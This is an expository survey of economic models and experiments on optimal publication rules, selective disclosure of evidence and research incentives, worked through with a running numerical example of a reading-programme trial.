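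Ronald Dye (1985) supposed instead that the holder may have no evidence and cannot prove that she has none. If there is an even chance that no trial took place, the developer publishes estimates above −0.39. This is almost the same cutoff as with the cost, but schools now infer an expected effect of only −0.20 from silence, because most silent developers have no trial to report and schools cannot tell them from those withholding bad results.

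Frankel and Kasy relate their model to work on costly disclosure, because in both the holder reveals only what is valuable enough to justify the cost. Verrecchia's firm discloses good accounting news for its own benefit, while the planner publishes good and bad surprises for the audience's benefit. When the planner publishes nothing, the audience can therefore infer that the result was unremarkable and has no reason to fear the worst. The planner would publish everything only if attention were free, which is the same outcome that unravelling leads to.

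### How people read silence in the laboratory

Unravelling depends on the audience treating silence as bad news, and in experiments people do this too little. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had subjects play a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least until they had received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were correct on average, so senders were withholding bad news because it worked.

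A follow-up experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, gave the sender two attributes to reveal instead of one. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to become suspicious of anyone who revealed only one, but receivers did not become more suspicious.

Neither design matches the situation of the reader of Sterling's fourteen trials, who sees a true result that someone has picked from a larger collection. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied withholding and picking in one experiment with 414 students in New York. In each round the computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both contained balls marked A, B, C or D, but the red urn had 45 percent As and 10 percent Ds, while the yellow urn had 10 percent As and 45 percent Ds. One player, the sender, saw the urn's colour and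 a number of balls drawn from it. She could show some of these balls to a receiver, who then stated how likely the urn was to be red. The receiver earned more for accuracy, and the sender earned more the higher the receiver's answer, whatever the urn's colour.

In each of the six groups, senders could show at most one ball or at most three. They had either that same number of balls to choose from, or 10, or 50, and everyone knew both numbers. The theory predicts that senders will show their best balls and that receivers will discount them, more heavily when there were more balls to choose from.

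When senders had no more balls than they could show, they withheld about a third of them, more than the theory predicts. With 10 or 50 balls, they rarely showed fewer than they could, because they nearly always had something good to show. If the sender drew only one ball and it was an A, receivers should put the chance of a red urn at 82 percent, and on average they did. If the sender drew 50 balls and showed the best one, an A is almost no evidence of a red urn, since a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 percent of the time. Receivers still put the chance of a red urn at 64 percent.

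To measure these mistakes, Farina and colleagues compared each answer with the best possible one, given how the senders in that group actually behaved. Receivers who saw all the evidence answered only 5 points too high after one ball, and after three balls their error was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those who saw nothing answered 10 points too high in the one-ball game and 15 in the three-ball game. Those who saw evidence the sender had selected answered between 5 and 12 points too high. Receivers therefore misread silence and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection caused more error overall because it was far more common. When senders could show three balls, the correlation between the receiver's answer and the truth fell from 0.59 to 0.15 as the number of balls to choose from rose from 3 to 50.

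The receivers had advantages that readers of research usually lack. They knew how many balls the sender had, and after each of the 30 rounds they learned the true colour and saw all the balls. They made the errors above in the last 15 rounds, after 15 rounds of practice. A head teacher seldom knows how many trials of a programme there have been, and may never learn its true effect. However, the sender in the experiment gained by misleading the receivers. An audience that rightly trusts its planner has less need to be sceptical.

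When senders could show three balls out of 50, 17 percent of them made the receivers' job easier by showing their best balls if the urn was red but holding them back if it was yellow, although this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". Receivers can also learn something from these senders' silence, and a rule against silence would remove that information. In a simulation of the one-ball game, forcing every sender to show the ball left the correlation between answers and truth at 0.32, and raised it only to 0.34 when the simulated receivers also interpreted the ball correctly on average.

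In experiments, audiences fall somewhere between the naive audience and the alert one. Farina and colleagues explain this by supposing that some receivers reason correctly and the rest take whatever they see, or fail to see, at face value. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, likewise argue that the evidence suggests people are not sceptical enough, but does not show that they ignore selection altogether.

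Their own model nonetheless has an audience that simply averages what it sees, and they use it to ask whether a planner could protect such an audience. Two advocates want to push the audience's estimate in opposite directions, and each owns a large collection of studies. One fifth of the studies have a result of 9 and the rest a result of 4, so the true average is 5. If the advocates get equal space and can fill it as they like, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and the audience's estimate is 6.5. The planner can instead assign each study its own slot in advance, which stays empty if the owner withholds the study. The advocate who wants to show 9s can then fill only a fifth of her slots, while her opponent can fill four fifths of his. The audience sees one 9 for every four 4s, and its estimate is 5. Even a naive audience therefore reaches the right answer from selected evidence, but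 only if the two opposed advocates have similar collections and the planner can stop them from reusing empty slots.

### How officials read results

The running example assumes that readers move towards a published estimate by the fraction that Bayes' rule prescribes. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this on policymakers in *How Research Affects Policy*. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, they asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, about half of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The average answer was 0.42 standard deviations. They then offered the officials the result of a randomly chosen trial, which might have had 123 participants or 4,667. Officials bid for it with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and most received it whatever they had bid.

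On average, the officials put about one third of the weight on the trial's result and two thirds on what they had thought before. They moved 46 percent of the way to the result of a large trial and 33 percent of the way to the result of a small one. They also bid about 9 percent more for large trials. Around 28 percent of the officials did not change their answer, 15 percent moved away from the result and 13 percent overshot it, although some of this reflects rounding, since they could answer only in steps of 0.1.

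Hjort and colleagues calculate that the officials responded less to sample size than Bayes' rule implies. Part of the explanation may be that the trials took place in Jamaica, Colombia and the United States, and the effect in Brazil could be different. Suppose each official's uncertainty about the effect had a standard deviation of 0.22, the same as the spread of beliefs across officials, and each expected the effect in Brazil to differ from the one in the trial by about 0.24. The formula for the posterior mean then gives a weight of 0.46 to the large trials and about 0.36 to the small ones, close to what the officials did. This shows only that their caution could have been reasonable, because the 0.24 was chosen to fit the large trials and the experiment did not measure how confident the officials were. They also gave trials from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than American ones, which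 is odd if they were thinking hard about whether results would carry over.

In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether hearing about results changes policy. They invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors at a national convention to a 45-minute session about reminder letters to taxpayers, and 38 percent of those invited came. The presenter described trials in which the letters had worked, as a planner following the one-sided rule would have done for towns that did not yet send them. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were using such letters, and attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Some mayors may have responded more to the idea of the letters, or to the session's focus on unpaid taxes, than to the trial results. Hjort and colleagues found no increase in another common tax policy, financial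 incentives for paying, which is evidence against a general change of priorities.

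## How the rule changes with the planner's aim

The ex post optimal rule favours surprising results because the planner wants an audience that shares its prior belief to make one good decision, and it averages the audience's losses over that belief. A journal may instead care about decisions readers will make years from now, or about never printing an estimate that turns out to be wrong. Its readers may also disagree with one another, or have no prior belief they would defend.

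### When another study is on its way

Suppose the trial of the reading programme yields an estimate of exactly 0. No school would change its teaching, so the ex post optimal rule withholds the result. A year later, a second trial of the same size produces an estimate of 1.5. Schools that never heard of the first trial move halfway, to 0.75. They would have moved only to 0.5 if they had seen both results, so withholding the null result makes them overreact to the second trial.

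Frankel and Kasy add this possibility to their model as a second period. A new estimate with sampling variance s₂² reaches the audience whatever the planner does, and the audience then acts again. The planner puts a weight of α on the loss from the first action and 1 − α on the loss from the second. With a normal prior, squared-error loss and a naive audience, publishing an estimate X brings a benefit of

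β₀ + β₂ · (X − μ₀)²

where

β₀ = (1 − α) · σ₀⁸s₂⁴ / [(σ₀² + S²)(σ₀² + s₂²)²(σ₀²S² + σ₀²s₂² + S²s₂²)]

β₂ = σ₀⁴(s₂⁴ + 2ασ₀²s₂² + ασ₀⁴) / [(σ₀² + S²)²(σ₀² + s₂²)²]

The planner publishes if this benefit is at least c. The term β₂(X − μ₀)² is the familiar reward for surprise, and β₀ is the value of publishing an unsurprising result.

To check the formula, suppose every variance equals 1. In the first period, publishing X changes schools' actions by X/2, for a gain of X²/4. In the second, schools that saw X choose (X + X₂)/3 and the others choose X₂/2, so their actions differ by X/3 − X₂/6. A planner who has seen X expects X₂ to have a mean of X/2 and a variance of 1.5, so the second-period gain, which is the average squared difference, is X²/16 + 0.042. Weighting each period by one half gives β₂ = 0.16 and β₀ = 0.02.

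At the running example's publication cost of 0.5, the planner is more selective when a second trial is expected. The cutoff rises from 1.41 to 1.75 because the second trial will partly correct the schools' beliefs anyway. The null result is worth 0.02, so it stays unpublished. These results change if publishing takes less attention and the trial is more precise. The next table uses a publication cost of 0.1, the value in Frankel and Kasy's illustration.

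| Sampling variance S² | Value of publishing an estimate of 0 | Cutoff with no later study | Cutoff with a later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.121 | 0.32 | none: publish everything |
| 0.25 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 1.58 | 1.97 |

A later study lowers the bar for publishing precise trials and raises it for noisy ones. Publishing a null result helps only if the later study is moderately precise. If the later study is nearly perfect, schools will learn the truth from it whether or not they saw the first trial, and if it is very noisy, they will ignore it. Publishing a null result, even from a perfect trial, is worth at most a quarter of the prior variance, multiplied by the weight on the second period. In the running example that is never more than 0.25, so a planner whose publication cost is 0.5 should withhold every null result. The case for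 publishing null results on these grounds therefore requires that the attention a publication takes up is worth fairly little, or that the later decisions are much more important than the present one.

This limit does not hold if the prior is so diffuse that the audience will accept almost any estimate from a single new study. The value of an earlier result then grows without bound as the later study gets noisier. Frankel and Kasy rule this out by assuming that extreme effects are sufficiently improbable.

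The formula also assumes a naive audience, one that infers nothing when no result is published. If schools knew that the first trial had taken place and that the planner was using the cutoff of 1.41, the lack of a published result would reduce the variance of their beliefs from 1 to 0.65. They would then give the second trial less weight even without seeing the first, so publishing the estimate of 0 would be worth only about 0.003.

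### Learning the truth and printing true estimates

Some people value knowledge about the programme whether or not any school acts on it. Frankel and Kasy model this aim with a planner who minimises the expected variance of the audience's final belief plus the cost of publication. The best rule is the same as under squared-error loss, because an audience that acts on its posterior mean expects a squared-error loss equal to its posterior variance. The two planners therefore minimise the same total, which is 0.76 in the running example under the ex post optimal rule.

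This result holds only if the audience is alert. A naive audience keeps a variance of 1 when nothing is published, and any published estimate halves it, whether the estimate is 0 or 3. A planner who wanted to reduce a naive audience's uncertainty would therefore decide whether to publish based only on the trial's precision. The resulting rule is the best non-selective one, and it keeps standard statistical inference valid.

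Accuracy is a different aim. Suppose a journal wants the estimates it prints to be close to the truth, perhaps because it dreads failed replications. Frankel and Kasy give this journal a benefit b from each publication and subtract the squared distance between the printed estimate and the true effect. It publishes X if

expected value of (X − θ)² = posterior variance + (X − posterior mean)² ≤ b

With a prior mean of 0 and both variances equal to 1, the left side is 0.5 + X²/4. An estimate of 0 has an expected squared error of 0.5, and an estimate of 2 has one of 1.5, because the best guess of the true value after seeing a 2 is only 1. The journal therefore publishes moderate results and rejects extreme ones. If b is 1, it publishes every estimate between −1.41 and 1.41, which are exactly the estimates that the ex post optimal rule withholds.

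The moderate results take up 0.34 of attention and improve decisions by only 0.10, so schools would be better off if the journal published nothing. Frankel and Kasy show that, for a given standard error and a given share of studies published, no rule is worse than this one for an audience that wants to minimize squared error. The conflict between accuracy and better decisions shrinks as trials get larger. With a sampling variance of 0.01 and the same b, the accurate journal would publish any estimate up to 100 in absolute value, which in practice means all of them.

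Aiming for accuracy leaves out what readers would have done without the published result. This matters even when readers take estimates at face value, which is the obvious argument for accuracy. If schools acted on X without discounting it, publishing would reduce their expected loss by X² · (2w − 1), where w is the weight that a Bayesian would put on the estimate. In the running example w is one half, so publishing any result gains nothing, before counting the cost of attention. Publication does harm if the trial is noisier and helps if it is more precise, and in both cases extreme results have the largest effect. A planner serving such readers should refuse noisy trials altogether and still prefer surprising results from precise ones.

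### Planning for the worst case

A policymaker who has no prior, or a committee whose members cannot agree on one, cannot average over it. Kitagawa and Vu (2023), in *Optimal Publication Rules for Evidence-Based Policy*, study a policymaker who judges a decision rule by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a choice made knowing the true effect. For a yes-or-no choice, regret is the size of the effect multiplied by the chance of choosing wrongly. The policymaker picks the rule with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible effects.

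The estimate has a standard error of 1. The planner publishes every statistically significant estimate and publishes the others with some probability between 0 and 1. Kitagawa and Vu prove that the policymaker should adopt the new policy if the published estimate is positive and toss a fair coin if nothing is published. The lack of a published estimate suggests that the effect is small, but it doesn't indicate the sign, because the planner withholds estimates evenly on both sides of zero.

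Publishing all results cuts the worst-case regret from 0.51, when the planner publishes only significant results, to 0.17. If the true effect is 0.75, for example, about three quarters of the insignificant estimates are positive, so a policymaker who sees them chooses correctly about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by flipping a coin. Seeing the insignificant estimates improves the choice to some degree for every effect other than zero.

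Kitagawa and Vu present this as the opposite of Frankel and Kasy's conclusion, but their measure of regret leaves out the cost of attention. They include the cost in the policymaker's payoff, but it cancels because regret compares the policymaker with an ideal one who faces the same publication rule and bears the same cost. They justify this by correctly pointing out that the cost does not depend on the policymaker's decision rule. That justifies ignoring the cost in the policymaker's problem but not in the planner's, because the total cost depends on how much the planner publishes. Frankel and Kasy's planner would also publish everything if attention were free.

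The cost stays in if we compare the policymaker with someone who knows the effect without having to read anything. Regret then includes c multiplied by the chance of publication. With c = 0.5, the worst cases are:

| Rule | Worst-case regret, attention ignored | Worst-case regret, attention included |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Publish all significant results and 70 percent of the rest | 0.24 | 0.62 |
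| Publish only significant results | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The worst-case criterion favours publishing more, but it favours publishing everything only if attention is free. When attention isn't free, publishing everything still beats publishing only significant results until c reaches about 0.69.

Kitagawa and Vu reach a similar conclusion in an extension where the policymaker minimises worst-case regret but the journal has a prior and accounts for the cost c. The journal publishes everything if c is below a threshold and no insignificant results if c is above it. With the running example's prior, the threshold is 0.21, so at a cost of 0.5 the journal would withhold every insignificant result. A journal free to choose any cutoff would publish estimates beyond 2 in either direction. Estimates in both directions matter, even though the choice is yes or no, because a policymaker who tosses a coin when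 nothing is published can be persuaded to reject a bad policy as well as to adopt a good one.

Few governments choose policies at random. Most keep their current policy, as if wrongly adopting a new one were worse than wrongly rejecting it. Kitagawa and Vu try weighting wrongful adoption by 3 and by 102.4, the weight at which this approach reproduces the usual 5 percent significance test. At 102.4, the policymaker almost never adopts a policy when no result is published. Worst-case regret still falls as the planner publishes more insignificant results, though Kitagawa and Vu support this only with numerical results and a conjecture. The work is also a chapter of Vu (2024), *Essays in Econometrics*, with the same conclusion.

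*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher 2026) reviews the wider literature on worst-case regret and notes a common complaint that the worst case is often a population nobody would expect to meet. The complaint has little force here, since the worst case is an effect of 0.75 standard errors, which is quite ordinary. The paper's general framework treats the cost of collecting data as a budget that the researcher cannot exceed. A planner who treated attention the same way would again have to select which results to publish once the budget ran short.

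### Audiences that disagree

The analysis so far assumes that everyone starts with the same belief. The Brazilian officials whom Hjort and colleagues surveyed started with different beliefs, so a result that confirms one official's guess may surprise another.

For an audience like this, the best thing to report may differ from the best decision to recommend. In *A Model of Scientific Communication* (2020, published in *Econometrica* in 2021), Andrews and Shapiro consider an analyst who reports a recommended action or estimate, and they compare two ways of judging the report. Decision risk is a reader's expected loss if she has to follow the recommendation. Communication risk is her expected loss if she combines the report with her own prior and then does what she thinks best.

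In their example, a trial tests deworming drugs that everyone agrees cannot reduce children's weight. By chance, the treated children may still gain less than the untreated ones. If governments must adopt the reported estimate as their subsidy for the drug, the analyst should replace a negative estimate with zero, which is certain to be closer to the truth. If governments can interpret the estimate and choose the subsidy themselves, the analyst should report the negative number, because the lower the estimate, the weaker the evidence for a large benefit. A government unsure whether to subsidise the drug a little or not at all can use that information.

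Andrews and Shapiro prove that the decision and communication standards can conflict completely. Suppose that one available recommendation is worse than another whatever the truth, as a tax on a harmless drug would be, and that the data can distinguish at least as many relevant cases as there are recommendations. Then any reporting rule that is undominated under one standard is dominated under the other. A rule is dominated if another rule does at least as well for every reader and better for some. Under the decision standard, the analyst can improve any rule that uses the bad recommendation by replacing it with the better one. Under the communication standard, if a rule never uses the bad recommendation, she can improve it by assigning that recommendation to one of two sets of data that she now reports identically. Separating them would help some reader and hurt none.

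Reports of real trials look more like communication. A 1996 trial found that 15 children on deworming drugs gained an average of 0.9 kg, against 1.0 kg for 14 children on a placebo, and its report gave both figures unadjusted. In a review of 20 such trials, four had negative estimates, and none of the four reports raised them to zero. None of the 20 reported an estimate combined with a prior. Andrews and Shapiro offer this as a description of scientific practice, not as a recommendation.

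Publication decisions raise the same problem, because withholding a result lumps it together with all the others that the planner withholds. Suppose the schools' prior means have an average of 0 and a variance of τ² across schools, while each school's own uncertainty still has a variance of 1. A school that expected μ moves by (X − μ)/2 when it sees X. Counting each school's gain by its own beliefs and averaging over schools gives a benefit of

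(X² + τ²) / 4

At c = 0.5 the planner should publish if X² is at least 2 − τ². If schools disagree about as much as each one doubts its own guess (τ² = 1), the cutoff for |X| falls from 1.41 to 1. If τ² is 2 or more, the planner should publish everything, since even an estimate of 0 corrects the many schools that expected something else. Null results gain some value, but extreme ones remain worth more. Frankel and Kasy draw the same lesson from their two-period model, in which readers who have seen different second studies resemble readers with different opinions.

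Disagreement matters less to a planner who worries only about the worst-off reader. Andrews and Shapiro show that a report that minimises the largest decision risk also minimises the largest communication risk. Such a report may still waste information that other readers could have used. For readers who do not trust any single prior, *Certified Decisions* (2025) proposes also reporting a decision with a guarantee of how well it will perform, so that they can judge whether to adopt it without much statistical training. Disagreement can also affect which study a researcher should run. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) looks for experiments that serve readers who disagree about how biased the existing observational evidence is, when the researcher reports the statistics and each reader updates their own beliefs.

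### Readers who only count

Andrews and Shapiro assume that readers can decode any report, however strange. They admit that an analyst who consistently reported high numbers for small effects would do just as well by their measure. Furukawa (2018), in *Publication Bias under Aggregation Frictions*, assumes instead that the policymaker notices only whether each study is positive or negative and adopts the policy if positives outnumber negatives. Real campaigns rely on similar counts. Furukawa cites the widely repeated figure that 97 percent of climate papers taking a position agree that humans are warming the planet.

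In his basic model, two researchers each have an equally precise estimate of the same effect, and both want the policymaker to decide well. Each can report a positive result, report a negative one or stay silent. There is no publication cost, so attention plays no part in the argument. With full information, the policymaker would adopt whenever the two estimates add up to more than zero. But a report of a positive result does not show whether the estimate was 0.1 or 3, so a researcher with a weak result does better to stay silent and let her colleague's report decide.

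Each researcher needs much stronger evidence to report a negative verdict than a positive one, because her verdict matters only when it would change the outcome. A positive verdict does so when her colleague has stayed silent, which suggests that his estimate was middling. A negative verdict does so when he has reported a positive, which means that his estimate was good. When I put the running example's variances into Furukawa's conditions, each researcher reports a positive above 0.31 and a negative below −1.04, and omits the 36 percent of estimates in between. The estimates behind the reported verdicts then average 0.19, although the average programme has no effect.

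Furukawa proves that this lopsided equilibrium is the best for society of the possible equilibria, and the only stable one among those he compares. In simulations of more realistic settings, researchers omit roughly 30 percent of results. When studies differ in precision, the omitted results are mostly noisy estimates of middling size, and the non-positive results that researchers report are either precise nulls or noisy but extremely negative estimates. Furukawa found that pattern in a collection of studies on labour unions and productivity. The argument is also the first chapter of his MIT thesis, Furukawa (2020), *Three Essays in Economics*.

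The benefit of omission is modest, however. In the running example, a policymaker who saw both estimates in full would gain 0.326 on average from being able to adopt the programme. The average gain is 0.308 in the equilibrium where both researchers always report a verdict, and 0.320 with lopsided omission. Omission therefore recovers about two thirds of the small loss from reporting verdicts instead of full estimates. A summary that pooled the two estimates would recover all of it.

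The argument also holds only if readers apply the right counting rule and use the verdicts for nothing else. A journalist who averaged the published estimates would conclude that useless programmes work. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* makes this objection more generally. Society gets most of the benefits of science through non-experts who apply findings or pass them on, and they are unlikely to know enough to correct for missing results. The paper concludes that mandatory pre-registration, in which researchers file their plans before they collect data, is worth imposing on scientists even if they would not take on the burden for their own sake.

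## Publication as the researcher's reward

Under the ex post optimal rule, a trial like the reading programme's has a 32 percent chance of publication. A researcher who needs at least a 50 percent chance will not run it, so the planner has no result to publish and forgoes the expected gain of 0.24.

In the slides for their paper, Jagadeesan and Viviano write her expected payoff as b·P(published) − C, where b is what a publication is worth to her and C is what the study costs her. If she does no study, she gets zero. Dividing by b turns C into the research cost k, and she does the study only if

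P(published) ≥ k

This is the participation constraint.

The constraint rests on the simplifying assumptions that the researcher values all publications equally, whether the result is dull or striking, and gets nothing from an unpublished study. She also knows no more about the programme than anyone else, so she calculates her chance of publication by averaging over the common prior. If a funder paid her directly, k would be lower and the planner would need to compensate her less through publication.

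### The constrained optimal rule

The planner now maximizes the audience's gain, net of the attention used, while publishing at least a share k of possible results. Publishing an estimate X still yields a net gain of m² − c, where m is the posterior mean. At k = 0.5, the planner must publish 50 percent of possible results, although only 32 percent are worth the attention they use.

It should add the next most surprising results. The researcher cares only about her total chance of publication, so she doesn't mind which results make it up. The planner can therefore take some publication probability away from a dull result and give the same amount to a more surprising one. Her chance stays the same, while the audience swaps a small m² for a larger one. The planner can keep making such improvements until every result it publishes is more surprising than every result it withholds, which means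 that the best rule is again a cutoff. In Proposition 1, Jagadeesan and Viviano give it as

publish if |X| ≥ the smaller of (1 + S²/σ₀²)·√c and |Φ⁻¹(k/2)|·√(S² + σ₀²)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. (If the prior mean is not zero, X becomes the distance from it.) The first expression is the ex post cutoff. The second comes from the researcher. Before the study, X is normal with variance S² + σ₀², and the planner needs a share k/2 of the results in each tail. Φ⁻¹(0.25) is −0.67, and multiplying 0.67 by √2 gives a cutoff of 0.95.

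In the running example, the cutoff falls from 1.41 to 0.95. The newly published results make up 18 percent of all results. Each improves decisions by between 0.23 and 0.5, or 0.35 on average, and takes 0.5 of attention. The planner's expected net gain falls from 0.24 to 0.21, still far better than the zero it would get if nobody ran the trial. Once the trial is finished, however, the planner would rather withhold these results, so its promise to publish them has to be binding.

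Other rules that give the researcher an even chance of publication do worse. If the planner published half of all results at random, its net gain would be zero. If it published every result above the ex post cutoff, it would have to publish a random 27 percent of the rest, and its net gain would be 0.18.

There is another way to read the lower cutoff. The formal proof attaches a price λ to the participation constraint and finds that the planner should publish if

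m² ≥ c − λ

Each publication now both informs the audience and helps reward the researcher for doing the study, and λ measures the value of the second effect. In the example λ is 0.27, so the planner should behave as if a publication took only 0.23 of attention. The value of λ also shows how sensitive the planner's net gain is to the research cost k, so a rise of 0.01 in k would lower that gain by about 0.0027.

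The planner's loss function, equation (2) in the July 2025 draft, contains a misprint. It subtracts the publication cost from the audience's loss instead of adding it. As written, each publication would lower the planner's loss, so the planner would publish everything. The proofs and slides treat the cost correctly.

The net gain under a binding participation constraint has a convenient form. Let R be the expected reduction in the audience's loss from publishing every result, σ₀⁴/(S² + σ₀²), which is 0.5 in the example. Then

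net gain = R · [k + 2zφ(z)] − c·k

where z is |Φ⁻¹(k/2)| and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The bracket is the share of the study's value to decisions that reaches the audience. The next table keeps S² = 1 and c = 0.5.

| Research cost k | Cutoff | Chance of publication | Share of value that reaches the audience | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.32 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
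| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the planner publishes 70 percent of results, the audience learns 99 percent of what it could, so publishing more takes up its attention and teaches it almost nothing. In the last row, the planner publishes every result regardless of what it shows. In this model, guaranteeing publication before the results are known is the planner's best offer only if the researcher would refuse any lower chance of publication.

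The swapping argument also works for other decisions, but securing the researcher's participation can reduce the planner's gain by much more. For example, a school might face a yes-or-no choice with a prior mean of 0 and the same two costs. Under the ex post rule, the planner publishes estimates of at least 1, which occur 24 percent of the time, and gains 0.10. To give the researcher an even chance of publication, the planner must publish every positive estimate, which lowers its gain to 0.03. If the researcher needed a higher chance, the planner would also have to publish negative estimates, which are worthless to a school that was not going to adopt anyway. Once k exceeds about 0.56, the planner does better without the trial.

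### Cheap and expensive studies

Jagadeesan and Viviano call a study cheap if the ex post rule gives the researcher a large enough chance of publication, and expensive if it does not. The terms compare the researcher's cost with her chance of publication, so a trial with a huge budget can be cheap. In the running example, the dividing line is k = 0.32. It falls when attention becomes scarcer or the trial noisier, because fewer results clear the ex post cutoff. With a sampling variance of 4, the ex post rule publishes 11 percent of results, so a study with k = 0.2 is expensive.

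In an example, Jagadeesan and Viviano suggest that if journals publish whatever passes a 5 percent significance test and the prior is very diffuse, only studies with k below 0.05 are cheap. That figure is too low, because 5 percent is the chance of a significant result for a programme with no effect. The researcher averages over all the effects she thinks possible, and under a very diffuse prior most of those are large. With the numbers Jagadeesan and Viviano later estimate from economics papers, she would have about a 25 percent chance of a significant result.

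A cheap study is always worth having. The planner publishes only those results that repay the attention, and the researcher needs nothing more, so the net gain cannot be negative. For an expensive study, the planner must also publish results that do not repay it, and those can outweigh the rest. Setting the net gain to at least zero gives the exact condition:

R · [k + 2zφ(z)] ≥ c·k

In the running example, the left side is 0.464 and the right side is 0.5c, so the trial is worth commissioning only if c is below about 0.93. At c = 0.95, the planner should not commission the trial, but if someone else had already done it, it would still be worth something to the audience, because the planner could see whether the result was striking before deciding whether to publish it.

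A quicker test doesn't need the normal distribution. The bracket is never more than one, so an expensive study cannot be worthwhile if R is less than c·k. The product c·k is the attention the planner must expect to use on the study, and R is the most the audience could learn from it. In the example, this test rules out the trial only once c exceeds 1, so it is slightly too lenient. Jagadeesan and Viviano also prove a condition that guarantees a study is worthwhile, which holds in the example up to c = 0.87.

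Research cost matters in the same way as scarcity. When c is 0.9, the planner should turn away any researcher whose k is above 0.52, but when c is 0.5, it gains from any researcher whose k is below 1.

### A sharper study or a cheaper one

Often the planner can choose between designs. Suppose the researcher could run a larger trial of the reading programme, with a sampling variance of 0.25 instead of 1, but at a research cost of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The planner sees the design, so it can get the trial it wants by promising to publish nothing from the other one. Its net gain from each design, under the best rule for that design, depends on how scarce attention is:

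| Publication cost c | Larger trial (S² = 0.25, k = 0.9) | Smaller trial (S² = 1, k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The planner should ask for the larger trial when attention is plentiful and the smaller one when it is scarce. Asking for the smaller trial looks odd at first, because one might expect a planner with little space to save it for the best evidence.

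This happens because the planner rewards researchers by publishing their results, which takes up the audience's attention. The planner must publish 90 percent of results to get the larger trial but only 50 percent to get the smaller one, so the larger trial takes 0.4c more attention on average. It also improves the audience's decisions by 0.80 instead of 0.46, an advantage of 0.34 that does not depend on c. The extra attention is 0.20 when c is 0.5 and 0.36 when c is 0.9, and it equals the advantage when c is about 0.84.

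The argument applies only when the more precise study is expensive. If it is cheap, the researcher's cost does not affect what the planner publishes, so the planner should always choose the more precise study.

Jagadeesan and Viviano offer an approximation for studies with research costs close to 1, in which the more precise study is better if the difference in R exceeds c times the difference in k. Here the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the approximation puts the switch to the smaller trial at c = 0.75, which is somewhat biased against the larger trial. Their Theorem 1 gives firm but loose conditions. Under these, the larger trial is certain to be better up to c = 0.68, and the smaller one is certain to be better from c = 1.29, by which point neither is worth commissioning.

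Jagadeesan and Viviano's main application is to drug trials. Instead of recruiting a placebo group, researchers can compare treated patients with similar patients in past medical records, which is much cheaper. The comparison may be biased, because the two sets of patients may differ in ways the records do not show. If nobody knows the direction of the bias, its variance adds to S². A study with a sampling variance of 0.25 and a bias variance of 0.75 would have S² = 1, like the smaller trial above, and more patients would not remove the bias. Jagadeesan and Viviano conclude that if placebo groups cost enough, journals may do better to publish such studies than to insist on placebo groups.

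That conclusion depends on what k means. A drug company that needs a placebo-controlled trial for regulatory approval will run one whatever a journal promises, so its k is close to zero and the journal should ask for the sharper design. The argument is stronger for academic doctors, whose main reward is publication. It also requires researchers to choose the comparison group before they see the patients' outcomes. Otherwise they could pick the one that gave the most striking result.

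Jagadeesan and Viviano also try to turn the theory into a rule of thumb. From the t-statistics of papers submitted to economics journals, they estimate that the prior variance is 1.87 times the sampling variance of a typical study, and they set the publication cost at 1.63 so that the ex post cutoff is the familiar 1.96. They then recommend an expensive study E over a cheaper and noisier one O if

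1/S²(E) − 1/S²(O) ≥ 1.34 · (1 − k(O)/k(E))

This rule should not be used as it stands, because it replaces R with 1.21/S², which is correct for a typical study with S² = 1 but not for others. For a study with S² = 0.25, it implies that the audience's uncertainty falls by 4.84, though it was only 1.87 to begin with. For the two trials above, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0.6, so the rule clearly favours the larger trial. With the same estimates, the exact formula favours the smaller trial, from which the planner gains 0.32, compared with 0.18 from the larger one.

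### How precise a study to ask for

A researcher who can choose the size of her trial may not choose the size that best suits the audience. In the appendix to their paper, Frankel and Kasy study a planner who announces a publication rule, after which a researcher decides whether to do a study and how noisy it should be. They assume that she would take part even under the ex post rule, so the planner's only problem is that her trial would be too small.

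Their Proposition 2 describes the best rule, which differs from the ex post rule in two ways. The planner rejects every study whose standard error is above some limit, however striking the result. For a study exactly at the limit, the planner lowers the bar for publication from c to c − λ, the same kind of credit as before. The researcher responds by running a study exactly at the limit. The proposition covers any decision problem and any relation between precision and cost, because a more precise study is never worth less to the planner, who could add random noise to its estimate and produce exactly the evidence of a noisier study.

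To see how much each change matters, suppose the prior variance is 1, c is 0.5, and a trial of the reading programme costs the researcher k = 0.05/S². Doubling the number of pupils then doubles k.

| Planner's rule | Sampling variance she chooses | Her cost k | Chance of publication | Planner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post rule for every trial | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Refuse trials noisier than 0.11, ex post rule for the rest | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
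| Refuse trials noisier than 0.095 and lower the cutoff there from 0.77 to 0.66 | 0.095 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

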